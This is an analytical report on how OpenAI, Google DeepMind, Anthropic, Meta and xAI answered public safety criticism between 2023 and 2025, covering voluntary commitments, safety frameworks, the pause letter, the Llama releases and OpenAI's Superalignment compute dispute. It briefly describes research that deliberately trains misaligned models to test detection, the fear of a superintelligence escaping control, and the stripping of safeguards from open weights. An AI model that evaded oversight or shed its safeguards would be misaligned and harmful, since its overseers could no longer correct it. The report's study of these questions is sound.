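# How frontier AI developers answered safety criticism in public, 2023–2025

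## The companies, their promises and how a reply can be judged

Between 2023 and 2025, the companies that build the most capable AI systems faced repeated public criticism over safety. Some critics thought the companies were releasing models without adequate testing. Others objected to what a particular chatbot had told a child, or to the contracts departing employees had to sign. The companies replied in social media posts, formal statements, revised policies and technical documents, and sometimes changed what they did.

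A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Five of them recur in these episodes. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought the technology to the general public after its release in November 2022. Google DeepMind is Google's division that develops the Gemini models. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and its models are called Claude. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, built the Llama models and let others download their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone with the hardware could run a copy. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and its chatbot, Grok, answers users on his social network, X.

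The companies' critics differed in what they knew and what leverage they had. Departing staff had worked inside a company, though a contract could stop them from describing it. Journalists obtained internal documents and questioned press offices. Legislators could demand written answers and pass laws. Advocacy groups compared the companies' conduct with their promises. Families sued after a relative had come to harm in conversations with a chatbot. Researchers at rival companies had the expertise to assess each other's safety documents, but also a competitive motive for criticizing them.

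### Model cards, system cards, system prompts and safety frameworks

Much of the dispute concerns documents such as model cards, which accompany a model and describe its capabilities, limits and safety tests. The idea goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which proposed short documents giving a model's test results separately for different groups of people, for instance by age, race or sex. It included sample cards for two models, one that detects smiling faces in pictures and one that detects toxic comments.

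A system card is usually longer than a model card and covers the product as well as the model inside it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the concept, on the argument that risk arises throughout the chain from data to product and that a card for the model alone misses part of it. OpenAI's December 2024 card for its o1 model is an example. In practice people use the two names interchangeably, as the Fortune reporters Nolan and Kahn (2025) do in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

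A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot before the user's first message. It sets general rules and a personality. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior* quotes one line from Claude's: "Claude doesn’t engage in stereotyping, including the negative stereotyping of majority groups." Most chatbots have a system prompt, but not every company publishes its own.

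A safety framework is a company's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) it counted twelve companies with such a framework. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk when it can meaningfully help a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, create a known threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

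The frameworks differ in strength. In the versions that METR compared in December 2025, all five developers named conditions under which they would halt a release, and all but xAI named conditions under which they would halt development. xAI's framework also sets out thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", wording that would make violations hard to identify.

### What the companies promised in Washington and Seoul

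On 21 July 2023 President Biden received seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fact sheet for the day, of which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) is an archived copy, presents the commitments in outline. The full text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Each company made eight promises:

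1. to have its own staff and outsiders attack new models in search of weaknesses ("red-teaming"), with attention to biological, cyber and societal risks;
2. to share information about dangerous capabilities, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with governments and other companies;
3. to protect unreleased model weights against thieves and disloyal insiders;
4. to reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
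5. to mark AI-generated audio and images, so that users can recognise them;
6. to report publicly on what its models can do, where they fail and what people should and should not use them for;
7. to give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. to develop AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

The sixth promise has caused the most trouble since. It calls for reports on "all new significant model public releases within scope". These should include the company's safety tests, the model's serious limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. They should include results on dangerous capabilities only as far as the company can publish them responsibly.

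The promise covers only models more powerful overall than anything on the market, which in July 2023 meant more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others. Read literally, it requires no report on a model that comes second. It also sets no deadline. A report published two months after release would still satisfy the wording, though it would be of little use to someone deciding whether to rely on the model in the meantime.

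Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House changed the scope for this round to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. Apple signed in July 2024. xAI did not sign in any of the three rounds.

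The signatories intended the promises to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues took effect. The next administration has since rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

The British and South Korean governments announced the second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, ten months after the first, on 21 May 2024, the opening day of an international AI summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists sixteen signatories. They include all five developers, including xAI, as well as Samsung, the French start-up Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai had joined by February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

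At Seoul the companies' main promise was to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The full text, available as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out in eight paragraphs what this involves. Each signatory promises to assess a model's risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also promises to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how it will keep the risk below them. If it cannot keep the risk below them, then "in the extreme" it will not develop or deploy the model. Each signatory also agrees to assign staff and money to this work, tell the public how it is carrying out its promises, and explain what part outsiders such as governments and academics play in judging the risks.

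The promises allow a company to withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. A company's approach also "may evolve", in which case it owes the public an update with reasons. A company that rewrites its framework therefore keeps its word on this point only if it explains the change publicly.

xAI was not part of the White House commitments, but it made largely the same ones by signing the Seoul text. The preamble to that text repeats the eight White House headings as "current best practices" to which the signatories commit themselves, including public reporting on capabilities and limitations. xAI therefore promised to report on its models, but later than the other four companies and in vaguer terms, because the Seoul preamble omits the White House's list of what a report should contain.

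Neither set of promises was enforceable. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* noted this about the first set at the time, and Wang and colleagues add that the White House created no mechanism to monitor it. The White House called its own text "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and at Seoul Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, spoke of a foundation for domestic regulation. At the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers had agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. By late April 2024, before the Seoul summit, three of the four had yet to do so, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites.

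The promises did give critics a standard to measure the companies against. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, Nolan and Kahn compared the release with both texts. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, told them that such lapses were "particularly disappointing" because the companies had made the promises voluntarily. OpenAI also measured itself against the promises. In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, it described the contents of its system cards in almost the same words as the sixth White House promise.

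The promises are a poor yardstick in one respect, because a company can keep some of them without leaving any public trace. It could, for example, guard its unreleased weights well or warn a government about dangerous capabilities. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on all eight promises, but could give credit only for what the companies had disclosed.

### Four questions to put to a reply

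Replies vary so much in kind that a common set of questions helps in comparing them.

**What did the company say?** This covers anything from an executive's post on X to a formal statement, along with its date. Making a statement takes the least effort of any part of a reply, and it can be hard to hold anyone to what they said. For example, when OpenAI signed the White House commitments, it wrote in *Moving AI governance forward* that it would "continue to pilot and refine concrete governance practices", and it is hard to think of conduct that would contradict this.

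**Did the company publish a document?** A system card or safety framework commits a company to more than a statement does, because readers can look for gaps in it and compare it with the next version. But a company can publish a good policy and not follow it.

**Did it make an operational change that an outsider can check?** An operational change is a change in what the company does, such as withdrawing a model, voiding a contract term or adding a step before release. Requiring that an outsider can check the change excludes many that may well be real. In May 2024, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee with, by OpenAI's account, the authority to delay a release. An outsider can easily confirm that the committee exists, but it is much harder to find out whether it has ever delayed a model. Publishing information can also be an operational change if the company does it regularly.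 Since August 2024, for example, anyone has been able to look up the system prompts that Anthropic logs and check whether the log is up to date.

A reply can also be judged by whether the change it led to was still in place a year later. By then press attention has usually moved elsewhere and the company has newer models on sale, so keeping the change takes some deliberate effort. For changes made late in 2025, a year has not yet passed, so this report uses their status in 2026 instead.

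### Why a change after criticism may have another cause

A company can pass all four questions even if its critics had no effect, because a change that follows criticism may have had a different cause.

A company may change a policy after criticism because it had already planned to, and this is the easiest cause to overlook. In February 2025 OpenAI announced that it was working on a revised Preparedness Framework, to be published later that year. A critic who called for a revision in March and then saw one would have had little reason to take credit for it.

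Companies may also be acting because of new law. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, requires a large frontier developer to write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. This especially complicates the question about the following year, since a framework that a company published voluntarily in 2024 and still has online in 2026 may be there because the law now requires one.

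Lawsuits also make it hard to tell whether a company changed because of public criticism. A company sued over a death has reason to add safeguards before the trial, regardless of press coverage. The family criticizing the company is also the one suing it, so the best available test is whether the company acted when the family spoke out or when its legal risk became clear.

Commercial interest also matters. Businesses that buy access to a model want to know how it behaves, and a chatbot that insults people or flatters them absurdly can drive customers away.

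Several of these explanations could fit Anthropic's decision to publish its system prompts. According to SiliconANGLE, Alex Albert, the employee who announced the regular disclosures, gave no reason for them. Users had by then made a hobby of extracting hidden prompts, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic releases AI model system prompts, winning praise for transparency* notes, so secrecy was protecting little. Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, recalls that the Anthropic researcher Amanda Askell had already gone through Claude's prompt in public that March. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted to answer critics of secrecy, please developers, or make official what was already half public.

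Some evidence can help show whether criticism caused a change. A company sometimes states its reason, though it has an interest in which reason it gives. A reversal within days, on exactly the point that critics had raised, is hard to attribute to earlier plans. If a rival that nobody had criticised made the same change in the same month, a new law or the market is the more likely cause. There is almost never a record of what the company would have done without the criticism. The White House did not ask companies to report on what they did about each promise, but Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories to future commitments do so after six months, partly so that readers can tell whether the promise changed anything.

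An invented case illustrates the four questions. In March a newspaper reports that a company's chatbot gives teenagers dangerous dieting advice. The company posts the next day that it takes the matter seriously, and in April it publishes a policy on health advice for minors. In May the chatbot starts refusing such requests from accounts registered to under-18s, which anyone with a test account can confirm, and a year later it still refuses. The company therefore passes on all four questions. But a state law passed in January had already required those refusals from June, so the newspaper's report may only have brought the change forward by a few weeks.

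## Replies to the pause letter and to the leak of Meta's LLaMA, 2023

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated eight days later, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Staff at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from new technology, wrote the letter after consulting researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

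The letter called for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included every key developer. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit. The letter also quoted OpenAI's statement from February that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied, "That point is now."

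On 31 March the Future of Life Institute added some detail in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said that products already on sale could stay on the market and that most AI research could continue. It suggested defining "more powerful than GPT-4" by a limit on the computation used in a training run, but gave no figure. It also believed that the companies would privately welcome a pause and that only competition kept them from stopping.

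### What OpenAI and Google answered

On 5 April 2023, OpenAI published *Our approach to AI safety*, a long post that never mentions the letter but bears on its main idea. OpenAI wrote that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release, and that later systems might sometimes need longer. It also argued that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", so a developer has to release systems gradually and learn from how people use and abuse them. It added that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

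That last point comes closest in the post to an argument against pausing, since it suggests that safety research needs stronger models to work on. It is a weak argument against this particular pause because the letter left OpenAI free to study and sell GPT-4, its most capable model. In the post, OpenAI endorsed regulation to make safety evaluations standard practice and called for global governance "so no one cuts corners to get ahead", which is close to what the letter said about a race. The company announced no operational change, and came closest when it said it was "looking into verification options" for users' ages.

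The letter was probably not the main reason for the post. According to SiliconANGLE's *Amid ‘hallucinations,’ OpenAI details how it’s striving to improve the accuracy* (2023), the post appeared hours after President Biden had called on AI developers to take responsibility for the safety of their products. An advocacy group had just asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. On 31 March, Italy's privacy regulator had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT, citing privacy, false statements about people and the absence of age checks. OpenAI's post has separate sections on protecting children, respecting privacy and improving factual accuracy, which match the Italian complaints far more closely than they match the letter.

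OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the letter on 13 April, in a video appearance at MIT. SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted him as saying, "The letter is missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause." An earlier version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, which he denied: "We are not and won't for some time." Fox News' *Elon Musk to Tucker Carlson* reports that he also agreed that the field needed more caution and rigour, but did not think the letter was "the optimal way to address it".

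Altman's complaint about nuance was fair to the letter itself, though the institute had proposed computation as the measure two weeks earlier. He also objected that the letter ignored the safety issues of what OpenAI was building "on top of GPT-4". The Decoder took him to mean plugins, which let the model use the internet and run code (*GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, 2023). A limit on training would not address the risk of giving an existing model new tools.

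On 16 May Altman told a Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to begin training GPT-5 within the next six months. If that held, training would start no earlier than mid-November, nearly eight months after the date on the letter. OpenAI had turned down the request for a pause but was apparently doing a good part of what the letter asked. However, Altman had not committed to the plan, and no outsider could check it. The reasons for waiting may also have been commercial. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had little reason to hurry while it still had so much to build on GPT-4. The developers also did not use the time for the joint, audited protocols that were the purpose of the pause.

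Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had replied on 31 March, on the podcast Hard Fork. His interviewers asked why he couldn't just send his engineers an email telling them to stop. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reports his answer that this would mean little if other companies carried on, and that there was "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved". The letter had covered that case by calling for a government moratorium. Pichai supported regulation in general but did not take up the moratorium, and Google went on developing Gemini, which it released that December.

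Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies. He said a "race to the bottom" had kept executives from halting their work.

Industry insiders revived the idea of a pause in 2026. On 4 June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. In July, people working in AI asked the US government to make sure that slowing down would be possible if it became necessary, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Both appeals came after three more years of progress, and Anthropic's was based on concern that AI might soon build its own successors, so they are poor evidence that the 2023 letter had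 persuaded anyone.

### Musk as signatory and founder

Musk already had his own AI company when he signed the pause letter. eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* describes a Nevada business filing that lists him as director of X.AI Corporation, founded on 9 March 2023. He presented xAI to the public in July. Fortune (2023) reported that the company's website named as an adviser Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of existential dangers from AI.

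The sequence invites suspicion because xAI had no model near GPT-4 to stop training, and a halt by the leading companies would have given it time to catch up. Musk could have signed for that reason, but this is not evidence that he did. He had been warning about AI for years, and that April he told the television host Tucker Carlson that it could destroy civilisation. He still went on to compete with the leading companies after signing the letter.

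### The extinction statement and Meta's dissent

Two months after the pause letter, heads of the leading companies signed a warning that sounded graver but asked much less of them. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* calls for the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did xAI co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu.

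The organisers wanted to show how many experts took the risk seriously, and a short sentence suited that purpose. But it has almost no substance as a reply to critics, because it specifies no action, date or responsible party. A signatory could go on building larger models the next day without contradicting it. Fortune (2023) pointed out that Altman had faulted the March letter for lacking nuance and then signed a 22-word statement.

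The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023) noted that leaders from Meta had not signed the statement. Two weeks later, at a company event in Paris, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, called it "just preposterous" to think that people might stumble into building a superintelligence that escapes their control (Kahn, 2023, *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*). He argued that nobody would hand great power to a system without testing it thoroughly first. He compared the safety debate to asking people in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, which nobody had yet invented and which engineers made safe once they had jets to work on.

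LeCun also thought rival companies supported licences for training very large models because they wanted to suppress competition from open-source models and smaller firms. This is plausible, but Meta could also be accused of self-interest, since a company that gives its models away has its own reasons to oppose licensing.

His argument depends on developers testing carefully and holding back what fails. BOOM's *‘Preposterously Ridiculous’: Meta AI Scientist Calls Fear Of AI Baseless* quotes him as saying "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it". Yet at the same event he conceded that people who called current language models unsafe were right. Meta was preparing to release such a model at the time, but he thought the problem mattered little because developers would abandon these models within a few years. That prediction had not come true by 2026.

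### The LLaMA leak and the release of Llama 2

Meta had announced its first LLaMA language model in February 2023 and given the weights only to selected researchers, for non-commercial use. In early March somebody posted the weights online, and the restriction then had little effect. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block an account or replace the model. OpenAI gave this as a reason, in its April post, for offering its strongest models only through its own services. A developer can't do any of these things with copies of the weights on other people's machines.

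In June two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risk before it released LLaMA and what it had done to prevent abuse. Kahn summarises their question as whether Meta had released the model irresponsibly, and says the fear behind it was that people would use LLaMA to spread misinformation, run scams and carry out cyberattacks. The senators' case was about what an ordinary criminal could do with a capable model that no company was supervising, and did not depend on superintelligence.

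Meta's most visible answer was to release Llama 2 on 18 July and deliberately let the public download the weights. Zuckerberg argued that openness improves safety because more people can examine a model, find its faults and fix them. He also said that it would "unlock more progress", as Taylor (2023) reports in *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually*. The next day Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, told the BBC that Meta's models were safer than any other language models that companies had made open. He said that current models were in many ways "quite stupid" and that the warnings of existential threats concerned systems that did not yet exist.

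Little of this answered the senators' objection. A model that is stupid compared with a superintelligence can still write a convincing fraudulent email. Clegg compared Llama 2 only with other open models, but the senators were concerned about what happens once a model is open. Zuckerberg's argument does address the objection, and it has held up well for ordinary software, but it only partly applies to model weights. Outsiders can find a flaw in an open model, but a corrected version reaches only those who choose to download it, and anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards with further training.

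Llama 2 came with more safeguards than LLaMA. Meta trained the chat versions to refuse harmful requests, published an account of its safety tests and set rules on acceptable use. These changes followed the leak and the senators' letter, but Meta was now making a product for businesses and the general public and would have needed most of them anyway. Critics had objected mainly to the model's openness, and Meta made Llama 2 more open. Three days after releasing it, Meta signed the White House commitments, whose promise to protect model weights covers only unreleased ones, so publishing Llama 2 did not violate them. Meta has continued to argue that open weights are a path to safety. In July 2026, according to The Next Web, it joined Nvidia, Microsoft and others in backing a letter that made this case.

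### The written policies of late 2023

By autumn, some companies had begun to write down the conditions under which they would pause development. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put its existing models at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or that showed early signs of being able to act autonomously.

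The policy required Anthropic to test for these abilities as it trained larger models, and to pause training if the matching safeguards were not ready. Anthropic also had to define level 4 before it trained a level 3 model. Unlike the March letter, which set a date and a length for its pause, the policy made a pause depend on a condition, so it might never come or might last for years. The policy also answered Altman's question about where a pause was needed, although Anthropic alone would judge whether it had reached that point.

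Before the summit at Bletchley Park in November, the UK government invited leading developers to publish their safety policies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so at the end of October. Because the government had asked for current policies, the companies committed to little that was new. OpenAI, for example, repeated a pledge from July to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023 to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Outsiders cannot check that figure without knowing how much computing power OpenAI had and how the company used it.

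OpenAI followed on 18 December with a "beta" of its first Preparedness Framework. It rated models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower in every area once safeguards were in place, and would develop one further only if it scored high or lower. According to a wire report by Anna Tong, an advisory group would review safety reports and pass them to executives and the board. The executives would decide, and the board could reverse their decision. The board had dismissed Altman a month earlier and taken him back within days, so readers had some reason to wonder how freely it would use that power.

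The immediate cause of the October documents was an official invitation linked to a summit. It is less clear what prompted the two frameworks. METR had been developing the idea of such policies that year, and both companies had signed the White House commitments in July. OpenAI had also announced a Preparedness team in October, before its framework appeared, and Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, told a Senate forum on 6 December that this team was driving the company's work on catastrophic risk. Neither company presented its framework as a reply to the pause letter, but the letter and the extinction statement may have influenced the frameworks indirectly, since they had helped to make such risks a subject for governments.

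Anthropic and OpenAI have both since rewritten their frameworks. The first versions also left out the March letter's call for shared protocols audited by outsiders, the part of the letter that would have most reduced the companies' control. Each company set its own thresholds and ran its own tests, and neither gave anyone outside the company the power to stop a release.

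## OpenAI's replies to the departures of its safety staff, 2024

Unlike most critics in 2023, Jan Leike had worked for the company he criticised. He had jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems until he resigned in May 2024. OpenAI replied first with posts on X and then with a new board committee, which it restructured in September. A separate dispute over how much computing power OpenAI had promised Leike's research ran through the summer and remains unresolved.

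### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Alignment means making an AI system do what people intend, and the team worked on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. OpenAI's existing methods relied on people to judge a model's answers during training, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and his co-leader Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, wrote that these methods would not work for superintelligence and that OpenAI had no solution yet. They thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction.

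The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then have it do that research on a very large scale. To train the system, the team would use other AI systems to help judge work that people could not easily judge. It would then automatically search the trained model for bad behaviour and for warning signs in its internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. The team gave itself four years to carry out the plan.

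This work takes a lot of computing power, or "compute", and OpenAI promised 20% of what it had secured by then. Leike wrote on Twitter that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

By May 2024 OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 members. In December 2023 it had published experiments in which a weaker model successfully controlled a stronger one. But Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had effectively lost Ilya Sutskever, one of its leaders. He had voted with the board to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, then said he regretted it, and never came back to work after Altman returned.

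### The resignations and the first replies

Sutskever announced in mid-May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI. In a friendly farewell, he wrote that he was confident the company would build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system as smart as any person) that was "both safe and beneficial".

Leike resigned the same week and gave his reasons on X on 17 May. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes him as saying that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for some time, until they reached "a breaking point". He also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. At least six other safety researchers had left in the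 months before. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Vox that he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly.

Altman answered on X the same day. He agreed with Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and said the company was committed to doing it. The concession was unusually direct, but Altman didn't name a specific failing or remedy.

On 18 May Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, followed with a longer post. They thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". This would take rigorous testing, strong security and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn read the post as favouring tests on models under development over theoretical work on making future, more powerful ones safe. If he is right, Altman and Brockman disagreed with Leike on substance, since the Superalignment team existed to work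 on systems nobody had built yet. There is a reasonable case for their view, because researchers can run experiments only on models they have. But the post did not state how much computing power Leike's team had received, although he had complained that it was sometimes short of it.

### The Safety and Security Committee

On 28 May, eleven days after Leike's thread, OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee. It was led by directors Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior employees also joined, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI would then publish the recommendations it adopted.

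This committee could only advise. Altman sat on both the committee and the board it advised, and he ran the company whose processes it was reviewing. The five employees on the committee worked under him. OpenAI promised to consult outsiders as well, including two former government officials, but did not make them members.

Taylor chaired OpenAI's new board committee, which reviewed processes and did not do the research that 25 people had been doing. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, was therefore not quite right to write that Altman would lead "a new team with the same charge" as the one he had dismantled. OpenAI did not present the committee as a replacement for the team, or mention the resignations in its announcement. It did mention that it had begun training its next frontier model, which is another possible reason for setting up a committee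 then.

Paul Nakasone, a retired army general, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. In August, OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who works on AI safety, was joining the board and its Safety and Security Committee, where Altman was still a member. Staff continued to leave the company. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left by late August.

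OpenAI announced a larger change on 16 September in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer listed. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests of major models, and it would have "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed".

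"Independent" here means that no executive sat on the committee. All four members were still OpenAI directors and would depend largely on the company for information. According to the announcement, the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", which leaves unclear whether it could delay a model alone or needed the agreement of a board on which Altman had a vote.

OpenAI added that the committee had reviewed the safety tests for o1, which the company had released in preview form four days earlier. The review took place before OpenAI restructured the committee, so Altman was presumably still a member. The remaining recommendations were mostly statements of intent. OpenAI said it would "look for more ways" to explain its safety work and "explore more opportunities" for independent testing.

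In *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, Morris (2024) interpreted Altman's removal as a response to concerns about conflicts of interest. OpenAI presented the change as the outcome of the 90-day review it had announced in May, and did not give conflicts of interest as a reason. Still, Altman's seat was the most obvious weakness of the first committee, and in July five senators had asked whether OpenAI planned to involve independent experts in its governance, naming the committee as an example. Outside pressure probably had some effect on the review's recommendations.

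Even the stronger committee, which could hold back a finished model, did not address Leike's complaint that the people researching how to control later models could not get the computing power they needed.

### What OpenAI had promised with the 20%

OpenAI stated its compute pledge twice in the July 2023 announcement. At the top, it said that it was starting a new team under Sutskever and Leike and dedicating 20% of the compute "we’ve secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said that the 20% would go "to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" over the next four years. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected "many teams to contribute".

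The words "secured to date" fix the amount at what OpenAI had in July 2023. If this was 100 units, the company owed the effort 20 units over four years, or five a year if spread evenly. If OpenAI's total grew to 500 units a year by 2026, those five units would be 1% of it. People who remembered the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power were expecting far more than the company had promised.

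Early accounts differed on who would get the compute. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that the new team came "armed with 20% of OpenAI’s compute", omitting that the 20% applied only to compute OpenAI had already secured. The South China Morning Post reported that the compute was for solving the problem and described the team as an additional step.

On 21 May 2024, four days after Leike's thread, Kahn reported that the team had never received close to 20%. Six people who knew its work told him that it got its compute through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and that managers routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. Five said the shortage grew worse after the November dispute over Altman, when the team lost Sutskever's influence inside the company. The sixth disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

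All six sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares they had already earned. OpenAI's exit contracts, which made the second fear realistic, were becoming a separate scandal that week. One source also said that OpenAI had never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

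The five senators raised the matter in a letter to Altman dated 22 July. In the first of twelve questions, they asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to give "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was giving instead.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to the US lawmakers on 31 July. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* reports that he said OpenAI was keeping its promise and that the 20% of computing resources would go to safety research over several years. He added that OpenAI had always meant it for safety work across the company, not for one team. In a 1 August post reproduced by LatestLY, Altman described the commitment as "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety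 efforts across the entire company", prefaced by "as we said last july".

OpenAI had not said quite that in July. The wording had shifted with each retelling:

| Who and when | 20% of what | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 5 July 2023 | Compute secured by that date | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| The five senators, 22 July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety | Not stated |
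| Kwon, 31 July 2024 | Computing resources OpenAI had secured | AI safety across the company | Several years |
| Altman, 1 August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

The senators left out "secured to date", so they were asking about a bigger promise than OpenAI had made. They also replaced superintelligence alignment with "AI safety", which made the promise easier to keep because a company can count far more of its work as safety. Kwon accepted the broader purpose but kept OpenAI's original, smaller amount. He gave no figure for what OpenAI had allocated so far.

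Some X users objected to Altman's version. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) preserves a correction that one user proposed to appear beneath his post. The user wrote that OpenAI had promised the compute "specifically to the superalignment effort" under Sutskever and Leike, and that the team never received it.

The announcement best supports an interpretation between these two. OpenAI promised the compute to a problem that it expected several teams to work on, so Kwon was right that the pledge did not belong to Leike's team alone. But OpenAI also wrote that the new team's work came "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and disinformation. If "safety efforts across the entire company" includes that existing work, Altman later widened the pledge. OpenAI's October 2023 policy paper had also described the pledge in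 the narrower way.
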